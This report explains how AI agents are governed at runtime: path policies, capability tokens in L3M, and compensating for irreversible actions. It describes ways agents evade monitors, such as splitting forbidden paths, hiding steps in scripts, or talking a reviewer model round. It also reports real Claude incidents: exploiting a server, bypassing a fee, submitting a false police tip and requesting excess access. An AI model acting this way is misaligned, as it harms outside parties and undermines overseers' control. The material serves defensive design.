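An agent that can leak data usually doesn't. The wholesaler's agent may read customer records and send email every day without ever sending the records to anyone. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore propose judging each action in the light of what the agent has already done. They call the sequence of steps so far the path and define a policy as a function

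π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity, P its path so far, s its proposed next action, and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only who the agent is and what type of action it proposes.

One of their example policies, on data leaks, gives each data source a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy scores the action by dividing the highest level the agent has read so far by the top level on the scale. Suppose the wholesaler uses a scale from 0 to 4 and blocks any action that scores 0.5 or more.

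| Step | Permitted on its own? | Highest level read so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read delivery records (level 1) | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Email a supplier about a late delivery | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3. Read customers' purchase records (level 3) | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 4. Write a summary of demand | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Email the summary to the supplier | Yes | 3 | 0.75 |

The emails in steps 2 and 5 use the same tool and go to the same recipient, and the agent has permission for both. The policy allows the first but blocks the second because of what the agent read in between. A check on the agent's skills and tools would treat the two emails alike.

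### What a path policy has to record

The harness can check each step without rereading the whole path. For the policy above, it only has to store one number, the highest level so far. Other policies require a record of whether a person has approved something or how many steps the agent has taken. *Agentproof* (2026) converts rules about the order of events, such as "after this action, that one must follow within five steps", into small state machines. The work needed to check each event stays the same however long the path becomes.

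The shared record Σ has to show which categories of data each agent has read and which tasks agents have delegated to each other. Kaptein and colleagues also save each proposed action, its score, the decision, and the policy version in force, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

All this depends on someone labelling the data and tools correctly. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on a related system. The system blocked every attack in that test when experts wrote the tool descriptions, and 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive.

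Another weakness of the policy in the table is that the highest level read never goes down. After step 3, the agent can't email a supplier about another late delivery, although that message has nothing to do with customers. Over a long session, the agent would gradually lose the ability to send anything. The merged profile has the same problem, except that here it grows with the number of steps instead of the number of skills.

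Tracking individual pieces of data is more precise. In ChainCaps, each piece carries a list of the places it may go, and anything made from several pieces may go only where all of them may. In one example, an agent combines a salary spreadsheet, which it may display but not send, with public information, which it may display or send. It may then display the resulting summary but not email it. As long as all the data passes through the system and the lists are correct, no sequence of permitted steps can add a destination that was not allowed for every original piece.

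Jiang and colleagues tested this on 82 tasks with five models. Attack success rates fell from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%, while agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. But on a harder set of harmless tasks, the system wrongly blocked 45%. It can't detect which parts of its context a model used to write a message, so it treats the message as if the model used all of them. Clearing the accumulated restrictions at the start of each task reduced the share wrongly blocked to 20%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another approach, which records events as a graph and evaluates an action based on the events that led to it.

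Clearing restrictions between tasks is risky when agents keep what they make. If the wholesaler's agent saves the demand summary on Monday and emails it on Tuesday, Tuesday's path contains no customer records. To catch this, the harness has to store the restrictions with the file and restore them whenever an agent opens it.

### Where path policies fail

Two agents can split a forbidden path so that neither agent's part breaks the policy. The invoice agent reads the purchase records and leaves the summary in a shared folder. The supplier helper, which has never opened a customer record, then emails the file to a supplier. Only the shared record can connect the two parts.

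Kaptein and colleagues give a similar example of two agents in a bank, one advising clients and one trading, which must not share certain information. In the software built by Kyvvu, Kaptein and Khan's company, the shared record can lag slightly behind events, so the policy may miss a violation when many agents act at once. For instance, the helper might send its email before the record shows what the invoice agent has read. Making every agent wait for an up-to-date record would prevent this but slow them all down.

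When an agent delegates work to a helper, a related question is what it should inherit from the helper's path. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing back at least the highest sensitivity level and any applicable barriers between categories of data, but they leave open what else to pass back. If the supplier uses its own agent, the two companies have no shared record.

Scripts can hide part of a path too. If the agent writes a program that reads the purchase records and emails them, the harness may record only one step, "run script". Jiang and colleagues attribute their system's remaining failures to such indirect routes through scripts and shell commands. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, below the level of tool calls, where a script's file access and network connections are visible. Its rules can also depend on earlier events.

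Recording human approval as a step in the path would help with the false authorisation in Xie's tests, because a skill's reassuring report would not count as approval. But Kaptein and colleagues' example policy requires only that some human approval appear earlier in the path. If a manager had approved the harmless email in step 2, that approval would also satisfy the policy for the summary in step 5. ChainCaps avoids this by making each exception valid only once, for one request and the data behind it.

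Finally, adding policies can produce more false blocks, just as adding checkers that must all approve does. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all policies into the probability that the action violates at least one:

combined score = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Twenty policies that each give a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, enough to block the action at the wholesaler's threshold. This formula is correct only if the violations are independent. If all twenty policies react to the same fact, such as that the agent has read a sensitive file, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. The scores are also uncertain, because in Kyvvu's software they are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with actual violations. The framework paper reports no experiments. It also warns that an agent that learned how the scoring works could plan a path that stays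 below the threshold at every step.

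## Letting capability grow while authority stays fixed

Checks on combinations work only while each agent's access stays the same. But agents create files, start helpers and give them permissions, so a company would like to know in advance whether a permission could ever reach an agent that shouldn't have it. Three computer scientists proved in 1976 that no general procedure can answer this. However, a program can answer it almost immediately under some restricted sets of rules. Some recent agent systems similarly restrict how an agent may extend itself.

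### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe permissions with an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, which is anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an object, such as a file, and subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent creates a script and a data file, then lets the supplier helper run the script and read the data:

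| | Matching script | Delivery data |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | own | own |
| Supplier helper | run | read |

A system also has commands that change the matrix. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it.

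A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell of the matrix that did not contain it before. Ordinary sharing also counts as a leak, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the right could leak.

They proved that no procedure can answer this for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof uses a matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps them in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and one extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that changes a few of these rights and, when the machine needs more tape, creates a new subject.

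In this matrix, the right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could detect every possible leak could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will finish. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do this.

The proof depends on creating subjects. Without creation, the matrix has a finite number of possible states, and a computer could in principle search them all. But a matrix with ten rows, ten columns and three kinds of right already has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, and Harrison and colleagues show that this version of the problem probably takes exponential time.

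Simplifying the commands makes the question decidable only if they become very simple. It is decidable when each command makes a single change, but such a system can't have a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner, because that takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard the single-change case is. According to Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, when nothing is ever deleted, the question remains undecidable if commands can test for two rights at once but becomes decidable if each command tests for only one. Spera's rules for combining abilities have a similar dividing line between one condition and several.

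*SoK* (2025) proves a related theorem, that no program can decide for every possible AI agent whether it would ever act outside a fixed set of permissions. Under both theorems, it can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. A harness can also still block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, because that requires no prediction.

### Rules that make the question easy

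Researchers responded to the 1976 theorem with the take-grant model, which allows only a fixed set of rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any right the subject itself holds.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
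- Remove: a subject can give up rights it holds.

Subjects can still create any number of new subjects. Yet in a system with only subjects, one subject can obtain a right if another already holds it and a chain of take and grant rights connects the two. A few more conditions apply if the system also contains passive objects.

Rights can move in either direction along a link if everyone cooperates. Suppose the supplier helper can take rights from the invoice agent, but the invoice agent can't take rights from the helper. The invoice agent creates a new subject and holds take and grant rights over it. The helper takes the grant right from the invoice agent and uses it to give the new subject one of the helper's own rights. The invoice agent then takes that right from the new subject.

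A program can answer the question just by following the links, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the system. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, also dates the first such result to 1976.

The answer may still be unwelcome, because any right held by one connected subject is available to all of them. If the wholesaler's dozen helpers can all pass permissions to one another, giving one the payroll password gives the other eleven a way to get it. But the company can discover this before handing over the password, and can remove the connections that would let it spread.

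Bishop describes another set of restrictions that makes the question decidable. Under these restrictions, a child never has more rights than its parent, and two different types of subject can't each create the other, even indirectly. In both cases, limiting how a system may extend itself makes it possible to settle a question that inspecting every extension could not settle.

### From a file to a tool in L3M

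Many agents can extend themselves in ways that widen their authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a browser agent that adds an extension and may gain access through it to the cookies that keep a user logged in. L3M, the harness built at Amazon, is meant to prevent this. Eisenach and colleagues sum up its principle as "Capability grows; authority does not."

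L3M represents authority with tokens, which are software values that only one module can create. Each token carries its own limits. A file token lists the directories an agent may use, and a network token lists the servers it may contact. Computer security has long called such tokens "capabilities", although they convey authority. A person writes a grant stating what the first agent may do, and the harness creates matching tokens when that agent starts. Every operation on files, the network or Git requires a token.

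Suppose an agent keeps searching a project for TODO comments, the notes programmers leave about unfinished work. It can write the search once as a program in Lean, a language that also serves for proving theorems, and save it as todos.lean. This is an ordinary file edit, so it needs no approval. When the agent next starts, the harness makes three checks:

1. It inspects the form of the file before processing it, because merely processing Lean source can run code. It then rejects any program that uses unsafe features or tries to make its own token.
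2. It checks the program's type, which in Lean can state what the program may affect as well as what kind of result it returns. The program must list the kinds of effect it uses, and it fails the check if it uses any others.
3. It compares the list with the agent's tokens and offers the program as a tool only if the tokens cover everything on it.

The program then becomes a tool called Program_todos. It lists only file reading, so it runs without review, using the file token the agent already holds. If a malicious web page gets the agent to add a line that uploads the files, the program fails the type check because it doesn't list network access. If the agent adds network access to the list, the program loads only when the agent already has a network token, and it can contact only the servers on that token.

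Child agents follow the same rule. When an agent requests a child, the harness refuses if the child's grant would exceed the agent's own. A parent also lends each child some of its "fuel", a limited number of model calls. If an agent with 100 calls lends 40 to a child, it has 60 left, so the harness would refuse a further loan of 70.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies a similar idea in Haskell, using types to control where data comes from. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from the DBLP database. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can produce a value of the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes the bibliography accepts no other type. A program that would write an invented reference therefore fails the type check and never runs. A sub-agent may work under stricter rules than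 its parent, but not looser ones. The wholesaler could use the same method to ensure that every refund amount comes from its order database.

### When L3M asks for review

L3M decides which actions need review mainly by whether it can undo them. It sorts effects into four tiers:

| What the harness can undo | Tier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes nothing | Jail | Reading the agent's own files |
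| The whole change | Tame | Editing one of those files |
| The change to the agent's own state, though others may have seen the effect | Feral | Committing work to a local Git branch |
| Nothing | Wild | Running a shell command |

Before the agent changes a file, the harness saves the old contents in Git. Someone who rewinds the agent to an earlier turn gets the old file back, unless Git has deleted the saved copy.

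A tool with several effects goes in the tier of its least reversible effect. But a tool counts as tame if tokens limit all its effects, even irreversible ones, because a person approved those limits in advance. By this rule, local commits and publishing code to an approved server are both tame. By default, L3M reviews every call that it can neither undo nor limit with a token. An email would therefore go out unreviewed if a token limited its recipients, even though nobody could recall it.

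When a call needs review, the harness doesn't ask a person straight away:

1. A second model, which has no tools, reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it. It judges the call "safe" or "wild" and may suggest a tame alternative.
2. The agent keeps the call, switches to another method or withdraws the call. A safe call that it keeps goes ahead.
3. If the agent keeps a call judged wild, it sends a defence, and the reviewer judges the call again. By default there is only one such extra round.
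4. If they still disagree, a person sees the call, the agent's reason and the reviewer's verdict, and decides. If nobody is present, the harness refuses the call by default.

For example, an agent trying to search files with a shell command may learn that L3M's own search tool does the same work without review.

### What the theorems cover

L3M is unusual in that some of its safety claims are theorems about the code that runs. Each one covers a particular check:

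| Claim | What the theorem covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A child gets no more authority than its parent | The comparison of grants when the child starts | Wider grants that a person makes later |
| A saved program adds no authority | The building blocks that the program names directly | Harm that malicious source code could do while loading |
| Nobody can skip review of a wild tool | Which calls go to review under the default setting | Whether the reviewer is right |
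| The harness can restore an edited file | Restoring the saved contents, if Git returns what it stored | Copies that have already left the computer |

Eisenach and colleagues argue that the individual checks together make the system secure, but they haven't proved a theorem that covers a whole session. They also haven't proved that only one module can create each token, a rule enforced by an automated check of the source code. The argument also relies on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, some small pieces of C code and the person who writes the first grant. The strongest grant includes an unsandboxed shell, which the argument doesn't cover.

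Formal proof exposed the easy mistake of assuming that every descendant's authority lies within the first agent's stored grant. Even a direct child's authority goes beyond that grant, because the child also receives rights to its parent's own branches, which the grant doesn't list. The correct theorem has to add those rights at each generation.

### Separation of duties

The tokens limit each agent separately. L3M also splits some tasks so that no single party can complete a harmful action. Whoever writes something shouldn't also authorise it, and whoever reads private data shouldn't also be able to send it out.

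For instance, an agent may edit a Makefile (a file of instructions for building software), but only a person can approve it. The approval is tied to a fingerprint of the exact contents, so any later edit cancels it. One agent can write and compile a program but not run it, while another can run the program but not change it. If a malicious instruction reaches the first agent, that agent can still write a bad program, but it can't run it.

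The same principle can protect an agent from hostile text. Suppose an agent has to sort bug reports that anyone can submit. A saved program passes each report to a new child agent with no access to the project or the network, and the child must answer a question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The program turns any other reply into "unclear". An attacker whose report takes control of the child can still cause a wrong answer, but can choose only among three words, which carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

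The same problem arises when an agent improves the harness itself. If its changes break a theorem in L3M's code, the new version won't build, but the agent can avoid this by weakening the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than that agent control the theorems and tests.

### The cost in completed work

The group measured how much these limits hinder an agent on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works on a computer and automatic tests grade the result. Every setup used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts at each task.

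| Setup | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls allowed | 40.5% |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls refused | 43.2% |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M with tame tools only, no saved programs | 24.3% |

With only tame tools, L3M solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with a shell, and had about half as many successful attempts (18 compared with 34). The limits on authority therefore substantially reduced performance on these tasks, at least in this first version.

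L3M with a shell also did much worse than Claude Code. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M, which may explain much of the gap. Claude Code could also reach the network from its shell, which L3M's ordinary shell can't do, so some of the gap may come from Claude Code's greater authority.

Self-extension raised the success rate from 24.3% to 27.0%, or one extra task out of 37, although the group had not adjusted the instructions to encourage agents to write programs. L3M may keep authority fixed while capability grows, but this test showed little growth in capability.

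Review made no clear difference to the number of tasks solved, but it added about 85% more model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds to each reviewed call. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a dispute that would go to a person. If the wholesaler's harness reviewed a quarter of its 10,000 daily actions, about 60 would reach a person, which is two hours of work a day at two minutes each. Ten times the volume would take 20 hours a day.

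The evaluation doesn't show how many dangerous calls the reviewer would miss. The reviewer initially judged about two thirds of the calls "safe". When the agent defended a call the reviewer had judged wild, the reviewer changed its verdict to "safe" about nine times in ten. The first verdicts may have been too cautious, or the agent may have talked the reviewer into accepting bad calls. To prevent such persuasion, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from its classifier's input.

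### Tools that other people wrote

L3M's type check works only on programs written in Lean, but most of the tools an agent might install are in other languages. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Brown University for tools that a company doesn't know or trust.

Their example is a tool described as writing text to a file. It also sends its own name and the text's length to an outside service, which the description doesn't mention. A program analyses the tool's source code without running it and lists every kind of effect the tool could have. The list includes both the file writing and the network connection, so a company that forbids network access can reject the tool.

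The analysis must cover every possible run, so it may show that a tool writes files but not which ones. A company that allows writing only in one folder would then have to reject the tool, even if it wrote only there. The tool's developer must therefore wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file or server against the rules for that call. The same analysis confirms that the developer wrapped every effect and that the tool can't alter the rules.

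Adam and colleagues tested four kinds of protection in three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and a harmful one. In one scenario, an agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project. This is harmless unless the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Acceptable versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
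| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These results show that the method can work, but three scenarios replayed from recorded sessions can't show how often it would work. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, and the group expects more false alarms in Python and JavaScript. The prototype also assumes that something supplies the right rules for each request, such as whether a particular file contains a secret. If developers don't add the sandboxes, the company has to reject many useful tools but doesn't lose protection.

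### Harm within granted authority

L3M's design assumes that an attacker controls the model and chooses its next tool calls. The tokens limit what the attacker can do, but the attacker can still do anything the agent was allowed to do.

New skills can increase the damage an agent does even if its authority never changes. Suppose the wholesaler's agent may refund up to €50 per order. Without a saved program, it issues refunds one at a time, and someone may notice a mistake after the first few. If it saves the procedure as a faulty program, one run could refund 2,000 orders, totaling €100,000, without exceeding the limit on any order. L3M's fuel wouldn't prevent this, because it counts model calls and the program makes none. If the payment service were an approved server, the refunds would also count as tame and go ahead without review.

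A limit on totals, such as €1,000 in refunds a day, would help. Permissions can also expire after a set time or number of uses, as in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system built on a similar principle to L3M's. There, each action must pass several separate checks, including ones on the agent's permissions, the task's limits and a budget. Human approval can't make up for a missing permission, so a tired reviewer who approves everything can't extend what the agent may do.

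### A secret sent to an approved destination

The take-grant rules track rights, but information can spread even when no rights change. Bishop gives the example of showing someone a document they have no right to read. The person learns what the document contains, but the matrix stays the same. L3M's tokens have the same gap. An agent that may read a password and publish to an approved server can publish the password there.

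L3M divides the work between two agents. One can read the private project but has no network access, and the other can search the web but can't see the project. The first sends the second a question of fixed length. If that question is the only channel between them, a question of *k* bytes can leak at most 8*k* bits, however much the second agent sends out.

This limit protects a large database better than a password. A 100-byte message could hide six 16-character passwords, and repeated messages could carry more. The timing and number of messages can also carry information, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total. Eisenach and colleagues have designed a meter that would count how much information of each kind an agent reads and sends, but they haven't built it.

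Zhang's Agent libOS instead attaches labels to data and checks them whenever data leaves. If a destination isn't cleared for sensitive data, a person may be able to approve sending that exact data there once. In 33 test tasks with 119 checked effects, the system allowed no unauthorised effects and blocked no authorised ones. These were Zhang's own tests. The system can't stop an approved recipient from passing the data on, and its approvals again depend on a person's attention.

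### Work that needs wider authority

Some tasks can't be done within the existing limits. If the wholesaler starts selling machines that cost €2,000, a €50 refund limit no longer works. Someone then has to widen the agent's authority, and L3M's tokens and theorems can't be used to judge whether that is wise.

Agents may also ask for more access than they need. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier stopped it.

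*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that authority vary below a ceiling that the agent can't move. The finance director might set the ceiling at €500 and let the limit rise from €50 as the agent's record improves. Each increase would require outside evidence, such as an independent audit, and not just the agent's own account of its success. Any increase above €500 would still need a new decision.

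Another option is to require fresh approval whenever an agent changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* discusses tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its instructions, tools and memory, so that any change invalidates the credentials. This would catch every harmless extension as well as the harmful ones. An agent that saves 20 artifacts a day would need approval up to 20 times a day, and reviewers would soon be back to approving one small change after another.

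### How people widen authority themselves

The case for fixed authority depends on the people in charge keeping it fixed, and data from Anthropic suggest that many don't. Users of Claude Code can write standing rules that let certain shell commands run without a permission prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one such rule by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

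Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it, so allowing one has almost the same effect as allowing any shell command. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of those who wrote a rule had allowed the agent to run arbitrary code.

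About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Writing a standing rule is a rare decision with lasting effects, unlike approving one command after another. These figures give some discouraging evidence about such decisions, on which Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gave none. They don't show that harm followed, and some users may have been working on machines where little could go wrong. Others may not have realised that a rule allowing Python allows nearly everything.

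Part of the problem is that the rules describe commands instead of effects. A rule that let programs write only in one folder would be easier to understand and would limit any program the agent wrote. Anthropic's auto mode now suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

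L3M's tame tools never interrupt the user, which removes one reason for writing broad rules. But L3M solved many more tasks with a shell, and many users would probably grant it one for that improvement.

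## Actions outside the system that cannot be undone

An agent with a shell and a network connection can change other people's systems as well as its operator's. The operator can restore its own files from a backup, but not a supplier's inbox. The operator's options after a mistake in someone else's system depend on the kind of effect the agent caused.

### Reversal and compensation

An effect is reversible if someone can remove it completely. For example, if the wholesaler's agent moves a meeting in a calendar shared with a supplier and moves it back before anyone looks, nothing remains of the change.

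A compensable effect stays, but a later action can largely make up for it. If the agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund the second charge, although the customer will have gone without the money for a few days.

A permanent effect can be neither undone nor compensated for. If the agent emails one customer's purchase records to a competitor, the company can apologise and ask the competitor to delete the file, but the competitor will still know what the customer buys. People usually call both compensable and permanent effects "irreversible".

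Database designers worked out how to organise compensation long before AI agents existed. An ordinary database transaction is all or nothing, so if it fails halfway, the database discards its changes. Until it ends, it may also keep other users away from the records it is changing, which is impractical if it lasts for hours. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into short ones that each take effect at once. The designer writes a compensating step C for every step T. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the first three in reverse order:

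T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

Suppose the wholesaler sells a pump for €800:

| Step | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the last pump in stock | Release it | Another customer has bought elsewhere |
| Charge the customer €800 | Refund €800 | A card fee or an overdrawn account |
| Email a delivery date | Email a correction | The customer has already booked a fitter |
| Give the courier the customer's address | Ask the courier to delete it | The courier may remember or keep it |

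If the courier's booking system rejects the order, the company sends a correction, refunds the money and releases the pump. The company ends up close to where it started, but the customer has received two emails and perhaps had a wasted appointment.

The address goes last because no later action can take it back, and by then every other step has succeeded.

An agent also needs separate authority to compensate for its actions. If it may charge any amount but refund at most €50, it can make the €800 charge but cannot correct it. The refund may also fail, for instance if the customer has closed the account, and the system must record each attempt so that a retry doesn't pay the customer twice.

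A saga's designer knows the steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses them as it goes. A harness could still let the agent call a tool on its own only if that tool has a compensating action, and send calls to tools without one to a person.

### What remains after deleting the agent

Say the wholesaler discovers on Friday that its agent has been misreading invoices since Monday. It deletes the agent and restores Sunday's files. This removes the faulty skill, but suppliers still have the week's payments and emails, and a wrong price list is still on a public website.

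Restoring the files can add to the damage. Sunday's files show Monday's invoices as unpaid, so a restored agent may pay them again. If the company kept the agent's log among those files, it also loses the list of people it needs to contact. A record of external effects therefore has to be stored where a restoration won't overwrite it. L3M's undo tiers reflect the limits of restoration by separating changes the harness can fully undo from those that others may have seen.

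Chen and colleagues warn that stopping a harmful event does not show that its cause has been fixed. Deleting an agent removes the cause but does not undo what the agent has already done.

### Four cases that are hard to classify

Suppose the agent deletes an unsent draft contract. If the mail system keeps deleted items for 30 days, the deletion can be undone only during that period, unless someone has another copy. A list that marks "delete draft" as reversible would be correct only for those 30 days.

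A message can't be reversed once someone has read it, but whether the company can compensate for it depends on the content. A correction may be enough for a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's bank details. The agent sends both messages with the same tool, so classifying actions by tool can't distinguish them.

Anthropic notes that the same code upload can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination is private or public, and its classifier now checks this first. A company whose code leaks can change any password in it, but it can't change its customers' names in the same way. Even changing the password only prevents later use and doesn't undo anything an intruder has already done.

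Deleting a public upload doesn't remove copies that have already been downloaded. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, during a security evaluation. According to Sophos, a security company, the package reached 15 systems. Removing it from PyPI would not undo anything it had done on those systems.

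Many small changes can be the hardest case. Suppose the agent corrects 20 product codes a day and logs the old values. After 60 working days, a program could reverse all 1,200 changes in seconds. But by then staff have set prices by the new codes, and suppliers have printed them in catalogues. Restoring the old codes would break this later work, so the company may do better to keep the wrong codes and correct the prices. Each change was reversible when the agent made it, but the company can now at best compensate for the whole series.

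Chen and colleagues point out that one successful route is enough to prove an attack, while recovery has to deal with every place where the attack's influence could reappear. The same imbalance applies here, because the log lists the 1,200 changes but not the decisions people based on them.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Some effects of this kind have already occurred in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four types of action on outside websites and servers:

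- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. It does not name most of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

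Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university and that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic could compensate the agency by paying the fee. Whether anyone can reverse the commands on the server depends on what they changed.

Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models did. The review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic then widened it to runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that allow access on purpose. It looked for severe incidents first, then milder ones, and was still reviewing transcripts when it published the report. The report doesn't include the number of incidents or transcripts, so we can't calculate how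 often Claude behaved this way.

The best-documented case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about murders, and Claude filled in the form and submitted it. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

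The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The department said that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay, from July 18 to October 7, was 81 days.

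The tip did little harm because the recipient marked it as spam, not because of anything at Anthropic. If an investigator had followed it up, Anthropic could have sent a correction, but the investigator would not have got the time back.

Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes some evaluations less realistic, because they use the internet to grade Claude on real-world tasks. According to Rijo, the new tooling blocked every case in the report. This is a modest test because the cases were already known. The repaired gates in *Bounded Loops* passed a similar test and then missed a new kind of damage.

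### Three actions that a classifier stopped

Most of the October cases were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. The same tendency appears in the company's everyday work, but there a classifier checks actions before they run. It concentrates on actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Anthropic describes three that it stopped:

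| What Claude tried to do | Likely effect if it had gone ahead |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | Permanent, once an outsider had read it |
| Kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete training jobs on hundreds of GPUs | Compensable, by running the jobs again at the cost of time and computing |
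| Grant full administrative control when asked for read-only billing access | Reversible, until someone used the access |

Claude then either found a safer method or asked the user. Only the first action would have had effects outside Anthropic's systems, so a gate triggered only by external effects would not have stopped the destruction of the training jobs.

Anthropic chose these examples from its successes, so they don't show how often the classifier fails. It's also unclear whether the classifier would have stopped the false tip. Submitting a form is a routine step in many web tasks, and this submission was harmful because its contents were untrue.

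For its tests, Anthropic has since built another classifier to detect models that try to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The cost of finding out late

If nobody stops an action, the operator can begin to repair the damage only after discovering it. The number of undiscovered effects depends on how often they occur and how long they stay hidden:

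outstanding effects = new unnoticed effects per week × weeks until discovery

If five effects a week go unnoticed and each takes eight weeks to find, about 40 are outstanding at any time. Finding each one within a week reduces that to five. If the volume of work grows tenfold and nothing else changes, 400 are outstanding, and the company would have to find each one within 5.6 days to get back to 40.

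A delay can also turn a reversible effect into a permanent one. A company that takes eight weeks to notice a deleted draft has missed the 30-day period for restoring it. Discovering a disclosure early can't undo it, but it gives the people affected more time to protect themselves.

Delays can be longer than the eight weeks assumed here. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One took place in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, but an AI-driven search for the relevant ones missed a set in which Claude had internet access. Staff found it while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. At five effects a week, a delay of about 30 weeks would leave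 about 150 outstanding.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to review them, so only automation could do this quickly. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Four known incidents are a weak test of the search, though, because a search that missed one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time.

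### Saving human review for irreversible actions

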